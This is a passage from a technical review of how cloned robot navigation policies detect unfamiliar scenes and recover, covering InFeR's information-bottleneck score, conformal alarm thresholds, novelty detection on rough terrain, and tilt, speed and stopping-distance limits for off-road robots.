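VAMOS follows the best of its proposed paths even if all of them are bad. A robot on rough ground also needs a way to detect when its policy has become unreliable, and something safer to do when that happens. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) added both to cloned policies without using recordings of failures. The robot detected almost every staged failure and handled most of them correctly, but the tests involved blocked paths and blacked-out cameras, with no steep or loose ground. Such detectors also measure how unusual a scene is, which is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A robot therefore still needs limits on speed and tilt that don't depend on the policy.

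### Keeping only what the command needs

A policy network has an encoder, which condenses the image to a list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into a command. InFeR adds two small layers between them, so that each number becomes a bell curve with its own mean and variance. The network then trains from scratch on the operator's recordings to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(a\mid z)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q_\phi(z\mid o)\,\big\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big]$$

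where *o* is the image, *a* the operator's command and *z* the condensed description. The first term is ordinary cloning, because it rewards a high probability for the operator's command. The second is a penalty for how far the encoder's bell curves are from the standard one, which has mean 0 and variance 1. An encoder that always output standard bell curves would pay no penalty, but the decoder would learn nothing about the image. Every detail the encoder passes on therefore has a cost, and only details that improve the command are worth it. β sets the price. Researchers call this method a variational information bottleneck.

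When the robot drives, the penalty serves as a score for unfamiliarity. A single number with mean *m* and standard deviation *s* contributes

$$\tfrac12\left(m^2+s^2-1-\ln s^2\right)$$

If a familiar path gives *m* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.8, the contribution is 0.17. If an unfamiliar scene moves *m* to 3, the contribution rises to 4.5.

Training keeps this score low for images like the recorded ones, but the formula doesn't guarantee a high score for other images. If fine ground texture never affected the operator's command, the encoder may have learned to discard it. The encoder may then also discard a wire across the path, in which case the score stays low.

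Wang, Loo and Hsu applied the method to GNM and to DECISION, a path-following policy with a memory of recent images. The training data was thirty hours of remote-controlled driving, indoors and outdoors. The compression reduced driving skill only slightly. Without it, DECISION succeeded in 90 per cent of runs on two ordinary tasks. With it, DECISION succeeded in 90 per cent of runs on one task and 80 per cent on the other.

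### What the alarm threshold guarantees

InFeR sets the threshold by conformal prediction, using operators' recordings that the network did not train on:

1. Cut the recordings into segments of equal length and compute the score at every step.
2. In one part of the segments, average the scores at each step *t* to get μ<sub>t</sub>.
3. In each remaining segment, find the largest amount by which the score exceeds μ<sub>t</sub> at any step.
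4. Choose a margin *w* that is at least as large as a share 1 − α of these amounts.
5. While the robot drives, raise an alarm whenever the score exceeds μ<sub>t</sub> + *w*.

With 19 segments in step 3 and α = 0.1, *w* is the second-largest of the 19 amounts. If a new segment comes from the same source as the old ones, the chance of one or more false alarms during that segment is at most 10 per cent. For ten-second segments, this still allows false alarms in 36 segments an hour. Setting α to 0.01 reduces that to about four, but requires at least 99 calibration segments and makes the alarm less sensitive.

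The guarantee limits only false alarms. It does not limit how many dangerous situations occur without an alarm, because the calibration data contain no failures.

Even the limit on false alarms can fail on new terrain. If an engineer calibrates the detector in a summer forest, fallen leaves in autumn may raise every score above the threshold, so the robot stops constantly. Fog may instead remove detail and lower every score, so the detector misses a fallen tree. Recalibrating requires recordings from the new conditions, which a robot exploring unfamiliar ground doesn't have.

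The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new segments would not change their joint probability. Wang, Loo and Hsu argue that their segments satisfy it because they do not overlap and each score depends only on images within its own segment, but these two properties are not enough. Twenty segments from one drive share the same weather and scenery, so they contain less information about the next drive than segments from 20 different drives. DECISION's memory may also carry information from one segment to the next unless the program resets it.

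Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had already used this type of threshold in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, for robot arms that fold towels or place a part on a peg. Their system, FAIL-Detect, calibrates on successful runs of the policy itself, whereas InFeR calibrates on operators' recordings. ELLIPSE's poor coverage with clean data shows how misleading such recordings can be once a policy drives. FAIL-Detect's threshold also changes from step to step, which suits towel folding because each run starts in much the same way. A ten-second segment of driving can start anywhere, so a changing threshold would help little.

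FAIL-Detect's best-performing score comes from a network trained to transform observations from successful runs into bell-curve noise. An observation that the network maps far from the centre of the curve counts as unfamiliar. With this score, FAIL-Detect detected failures faster and more accurately than earlier detectors, in simulation and on real robot arms. The tests involved no driving, so they don't show how reliably FAIL-Detect would warn of a fall.

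### Finding the cause and backing away

After an alarm, InFeR uses Grad-CAM to look for the part of the image responsible. Grad-CAM computes how strongly the score depends on each of the encoder's feature maps and combines the maps into a heat map over the image. The program divides the heat map into left, centre and right strips. If the cause is on the left or right, the robot turns away from it. Otherwise the robot backs up by replaying its recent commands in reverse. After a set number of failed attempts, it stops and calls for help.

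Wang, Loo and Hsu tested this on Spot with three cameras. They staged each kind of failure 20 times, each time after about eight seconds of normal driving. The table gives the results for DECISION and for a version that chose its recovery moves at random. A trial counts as handled if the robot recovered or, for blacked-out images and dead ends, called for help.

| Staged failure | Detected, of 20 | Handled, InFeR | Handled, random moves | Mean time, InFeR (s) | Mean time, random moves (s) |
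|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacked-out images | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Dead end | 20 | 19 | 15 | 11.3 | 19.8 |
| Obstacles with a way out | 20 | 15 | 11 | 7.3 | 12.1 |
| Moving obstacle close by | 18 | 17 | 11 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

Knowing where the cause lies clearly helped. Excluding the trials with blacked-out images, where direction is irrelevant, InFeR handled 51 of 60 trials and the random version handled 37. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1 per cent of the time. InFeR's failures among obstacles came partly from false spots on the heat map, which steered the robot back to where it was stuck.

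The GNM version handled all 20 trials with blacked-out images and 19 of 20 with a goal it could not reach, but only 14 of 20 with a moving obstacle. Its coarser heat map may explain the difference.

The trials don't show how often the alarm would go off during hours of normal driving. A separate test used 180 ten-second recordings, half of them with a failure near the end. InFeR with DECISION was better than the other detectors at telling the two kinds of recording apart, though it sometimes raised an alarm too early because of chairs and tables.

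A robot running DECISION with InFeR also completed a 300-metre route through a cluttered indoor plaza and a park with forested paths, without any intervention. It freed itself from clutter and from a corner, and turned away from a railing, a kind of object missing from its training data. The robot followed paths rather than crossing rough terrain, and none of the staged failures involved a slope, loose ground or a drop. The route was a single demonstration, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

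InFeR's rule of calling for help only after its recovery attempts have failed would be dangerous off-road. A robot with blacked-out cameras first spends five seconds turning or backing up without usable images. This is mostly harmless in a corridor, but a robot near a ledge should stop at once.

### Slowing down instead of calling for help

The robot in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) instead switches to a cautious, hand-designed way of driving whenever it detects an unfamiliar scene. In familiar surroundings, the learned network drove 50 per cent faster than this safe baseline. A false alarm therefore only slows the robot. If the baseline drives at 1 metre per second and the network at 1.5, false alarms on a fifth of the route lower the average speed to 1.36. InFeR's false alarms are more disruptive because each one sends the robot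 backwards or calls a person.

Richter and Roy conclude that such a robot can go anywhere, whether or not its training was appropriate. This is true only if the detector recognises every unfamiliar scene and the baseline is safe in all of them. Indoors, keeping clear of everything the sensors detect is nearly safe. On rough ground no such baseline exists, because even a cautious driver who avoids every obstacle can sink into mud.

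Their detector rebuilds the image and measures the error, as Pomerleau's did. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021) calls this approach naive, because the network also learns to rebuild new images that have the same general structure as the old ones. It proposes comparing the system's outputs for the original and rebuilt images, which for a driving policy would be two steering commands. A patch of flowers rebuilt as plain grass would cause no alarm, because both images lead to the same command. For the same reason, the detector would miss a rock that the policy ignores.

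Wang, Loo and Hsu found a related weakness in detectors based on rebuilding, which reacted to fine detail anywhere in the image and tended to miss blocked paths with few visual features. This weakness would probably be worse off the road, where leaves and gravel fill the image with fine detail. Detection improved when they replaced one such network's rebuilding error with InFeR's score, without changing the network's weights.

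### Unfamiliar ground and dangerous ground

Wellhausen, Ranftl and Hutter (2020), in *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection*, tested anomaly detection on natural ground. They trained a model on colour and depth images of terrain that the legged robot ANYmal had crossed under remote control, and treated anything unlike that terrain as unsafe. Given one random passable patch and one random impassable patch, the detector rated the passable one as more familiar 95 per cent of the time.

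That figure doesn't show how often the robot would stop unnecessarily. Suppose an engineer sets a strict threshold that lets very few impassable patches through, and the detector accepts 75 per cent of the passable ones. If the errors were independent, the detector would accept all five patches on a passable five-patch path only 24 per cent of the time. Neighbouring patches look alike, so the true share would be higher, but the detector could still reject much of the ground the robot can cross.

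The detector flagged tall vegetation as unfamiliar, although robots can often drive through vegetation. Failing to flag dangerous ground is worse, because mud, sand and water can look flat and ordinary but still trap a robot.

| Ground ahead | Familiar to the detector | Unfamiliar to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Dry soil: the robot drives on | Flowers, or a thin layer of snow: a needless stop |
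| Dangerous | Grass over a rock, or crusted mud: no alarm | A new kind of ditch: a justified stop |

A better novelty score can't correct the lower-left case, because the detector correctly scores the scene as familiar. The robot needs other information, such as examples of failures or a sensor that measures how the ground affects its wheels.

A legged robot may cross a patch of ground safely when walking slowly but fail on it when moving faster, as Singh, Aluckal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion*. Their model uses ground heights and the commanded speed to predict where the feet will land. As in EnsembleDAgger, they measure uncertainty by how much predictions disagree, here using 60 predictions from three networks with random parts switched off. In simulation, a planner that avoided uncertain ground had a 37 per cent lower error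 in predicted stability. The evidence from the real robot was weak, as foothold errors were larger on the stretches flagged as unfamiliar than on the rest in only three of nine runs.

An alarm must also come early enough for the robot to stop safely. *GrASPE* (2022) criticises the method of Wellhausen and colleagues for assuming constant lighting and ignoring failures further ahead. *Proactive Anomaly Detection for Robot Navigation with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2022) instead uses the planned path, a camera image and a laser scan to predict the probability of failure at each step along the path. The robot can then stop before it reaches a place where only a person could rescue it. The laser also helps when something covers the camera, which often causes false alarms in detectors with a single sensor.

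### Learning from recorded collisions

Examples of failures could show a policy which familiar situations are dangerous. Copying them would teach the policy to crash, so *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses collisions only to estimate how good each situation is. The policy learns only from successful runs, but training weights each recorded command by e<sup>*A*</sup>, where *A* measures how much better the command is than usual in that situation. A command with *A* = 0.5 gets a weight of 1.65, and one with *A* = −0.5 gets 0.61. Commands that brought the robot close to a collision during a successful run therefore count for less.

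| Training method | Success (%) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, successful runs only | 82.2 | 13.1 |
| Weighted learning, successful runs only | 83.3 | 12.3 |
| Weighted learning, collisions mixed in | 80.8 | 14.8 |
| Weighted learning, collisions used for estimates only | 85.3 | 10.9 |

Mixing the collisions into the training data made the policy worse than plain cloning, as expected. The improvement from the better method is small, corresponding to 49 collisions in 450 simulated runs, compared with 59 for cloning. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about a third of the time. The demonstrations came from a trained policy instead of a person, and all the rooms had flat floors.

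The idea may matter more off-road, where familiar-looking ground causes more of the failures. But someone first has to record those failures, and a rollover costs far more than a bump against an office chair. Simulated failures are cheaper, but the simulator must reproduce mud and loose stones correctly.

### Tilt limits

Engineers can also impose limits that apply whatever the policy outputs. Simple programs between the policy and the motors can cap the robot's speed, stop it if it tilts too far and keep it out of forbidden zones marked on a map. A supervisor can also stop it with a button. The programs work without detecting unfamiliar ground, but someone has to set their limits.

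For a tilt cut-off, the starting point is the angle at which a stationary robot tips over. Imagine a robot standing across a slope. Gravity acts straight down from its centre of mass. The robot stays upright as long as this vertical line meets the ground between its upper and lower wheels, and starts to tip when the line passes through the lower wheels. If *b* is half the track width (the distance between left and right wheels) and *h* is the height of the centre of mass above the ground, this happens at

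$$\theta_{\text{tip}}=\arctan\frac{b}{h}$$

A robot with a track width of 50 centimetres and its centre of mass 30 centimetres above the ground tips over at 40 degrees. If a heavy battery mounted on top raises the centre of mass to 35 centimetres, the robot tips over at 36 degrees.

The cut-off has to be well below this. If the upper wheels climb a stone 10 centimetres high, the robot leans by another 12 degrees. Turning uphill at 2 metres per second on a radius of 2 metres pushes it down the slope, which has the same effect as leaning another 12 degrees. On a 20-degree slope, the stone and the turn bring the total to about 43 degrees, enough to tip the robot if its lower wheels don't slide.

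On a smooth slope with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the wheels start to slide at arctan 0.5, or about 27 degrees, so this robot would slide before it tipped. A rock that catches the lower wheels can then turn the slide into a rollover.

A cut-off based on measured tilt also reacts late. If a wheel drops off a rock and the robot rolls at 60 degrees per second, its tilt goes from 25 to 40 degrees in a quarter of a second, and switching off the motors won't stop the roll. Three of the Verti-Wheeler researchers built a planner that predicts the tilt from a height map. This gives more time to react, but only where the map is accurate.

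### Stopping distance and speed caps

A robot braking as hard as its wheels can grip comes to rest after

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2g(\mu\cos\theta-\sin\theta)}$$

where *v* is its speed, *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared, μ is the friction coefficient and θ is the downhill slope. At 2 metres per second the distances are:

| Ground | Friction 0.5 | Friction 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 15° uphill | 0.27 m | 0.37 m |
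| Flat | 0.41 m | 0.68 m |
| 15° downhill | 0.91 m | 6.6 m |

Going downhill more than doubles the stopping distance when the friction coefficient μ is 0.5. When μ is 0.3, as it might be on wet leaves, the distance increases nearly tenfold because gravity cancels almost all the braking force. On a slope steeper than arctan μ, braking can't stop the robot.

These distances don't include reaction time. If the sensors and software take 0.3 seconds to react, the robot travels another 0.6 metres at 2 metres per second. A supervisor who needs one second to react adds 2 metres, so the robot would stop about 2.9 metres further down the 15-degree slope even with good grip.

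A speed cap should let the robot stop within the distance at which it can detect a hazard. If the robot can detect a drop only 1 metre ahead on that slope and reacts in 0.3 seconds, it can drive at up to 1.5 metres per second with a friction coefficient of 0.5, or 0.7 metres per second with a coefficient of 0.3. Because the robot usually can't measure friction before it brakes, the cap should be based on the lower coefficient.

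Forbidden zones need a margin for the same reason. With a position error of up to 2 metres, a robot driving down that slope towards a cliff at 2 metres per second should start braking at least 3.5 metres before the mapped edge. That allows 2 metres for the position error, 0.6 for the reaction and 0.9 for braking, assuming good grip. The zones protect the robot only from hazards on the map.

### When stopping or reversing is unsafe

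Sudden braking on a steep, loose slope can lock the wheels. The robot then slides and can no longer steer, whereas gentler braking might have kept it on course. On soft ground, a robot that stops loses the momentum that was carrying it through, and its wheels may dig in when they start turning again. A wheeled robot that stops halfway over a log may rest on its underside with its wheels off the ground. A legged robot with a foot raised has to finish the step before it can stand still.

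Reversing is risky because many robots have no rear camera. InFeR works without one by replaying recent commands in reverse, on the assumption that this takes the robot back over ground it has already crossed. That assumption fails when the robot slips by different amounts in each direction. Suppose a robot climbs a loose slope for four seconds at a commanded speed of 0.5 metres per second with a slip ratio of 0.4, and so covers 1.2 metres. If the slip ratio is only 0.1 on the way down, the same commands in reverse take it 1.8 metres. It ends up 60 centimetres behind its starting point, on ground it may never have crossed. Tracking the recorded positions instead of the commands would avoid this overshoot, provided the position estimate is good.

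Turning away from the cause can also be dangerous. If a robot facing straight up a slope turns left, it ends up sideways across the slope, where its stability depends on its width instead of its length, which is usually greater.

The safest response depends on the ground under the robot as well as the scene ahead. On firm, level ground, stopping is nearly always right. On a slope or in mud, the robot may first have to drive slowly to a better place, so it needs to choose stopping places in advance. Calling for help requires a working radio link, so a robot that loses contact behind a ridge should be able to stop without a command from its supervisor.

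### Layers with formal certificates

None of these limits comes with a proof that the robot will stay near the path its operator would have taken. Gahlawat and colleagues try to provide one for their two layers, a cloned policy and the low-level controller beneath it. They define the gap as the average distance between the robot and the expert's path at the moment when that average is largest, and prove that

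$$\text{gap}\le\rho_{\text{policy}}+\rho_{\text{disturbance}}$$

where the first bound covers imitation errors and the second covers everything the model of the robot leaves out.

To keep the first bound small, training matches both the expert's commands and how those commands change when the robot's state changes slightly. The recordings in the proof by Simchowitz and colleagues lack information about these changes, so they don't show how the expert would correct a sideways deviation. Ordinary recordings of human drivers lack it too, so an engineer would have to estimate it, perhaps from recordings with deliberate deviations, or use a program as the expert.

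The low-level controller predicts the robot's next state, compares the prediction with the measured state and attributes the difference to a disturbance. It smooths this estimate and subtracts it from the next command. The method needs no training data, but the proof requires several things to be known in advance:

- how large the unknown forces can become;
- how the commands act on the robot's state;
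- how quickly two neighbouring runs converge when the expert drives;
- how sharply the expert's and the learned policy's commands can change from one state to the next.

Convergence is the hardest of these to guarantee off-road. If the gap between two runs halves every second, a 20-centimetre deviation falls to 5 centimetres after two seconds. But if that deviation takes the robot to the left of a boulder in one run and to the right in the other, the paths separate.

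Gahlawat and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated system with four state variables, using 20 expert runs for training and 100 test runs. Under disturbances, the cloned policy alone became unstable, while the two layers together kept the gap bounded. The controller could directly counteract a disturbance in any variable because the system had a separate input for each one. An ordinary wheeled robot lacks inputs for some motions, since it has no motor to push it sideways up a slope or roll it upright.

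Even a valid certificate bounds only the robot's distance from the expert's path, which may itself run close to a hazard. If the two bounds add up to 25 centimetres and the expert drove 20 centimetres from a ledge, the certificate doesn't rule out a fall. Once someone has shown that the assumptions hold on real ground, an engineer could use the certificate to decide how much clearance the expert must keep during the demonstrations.
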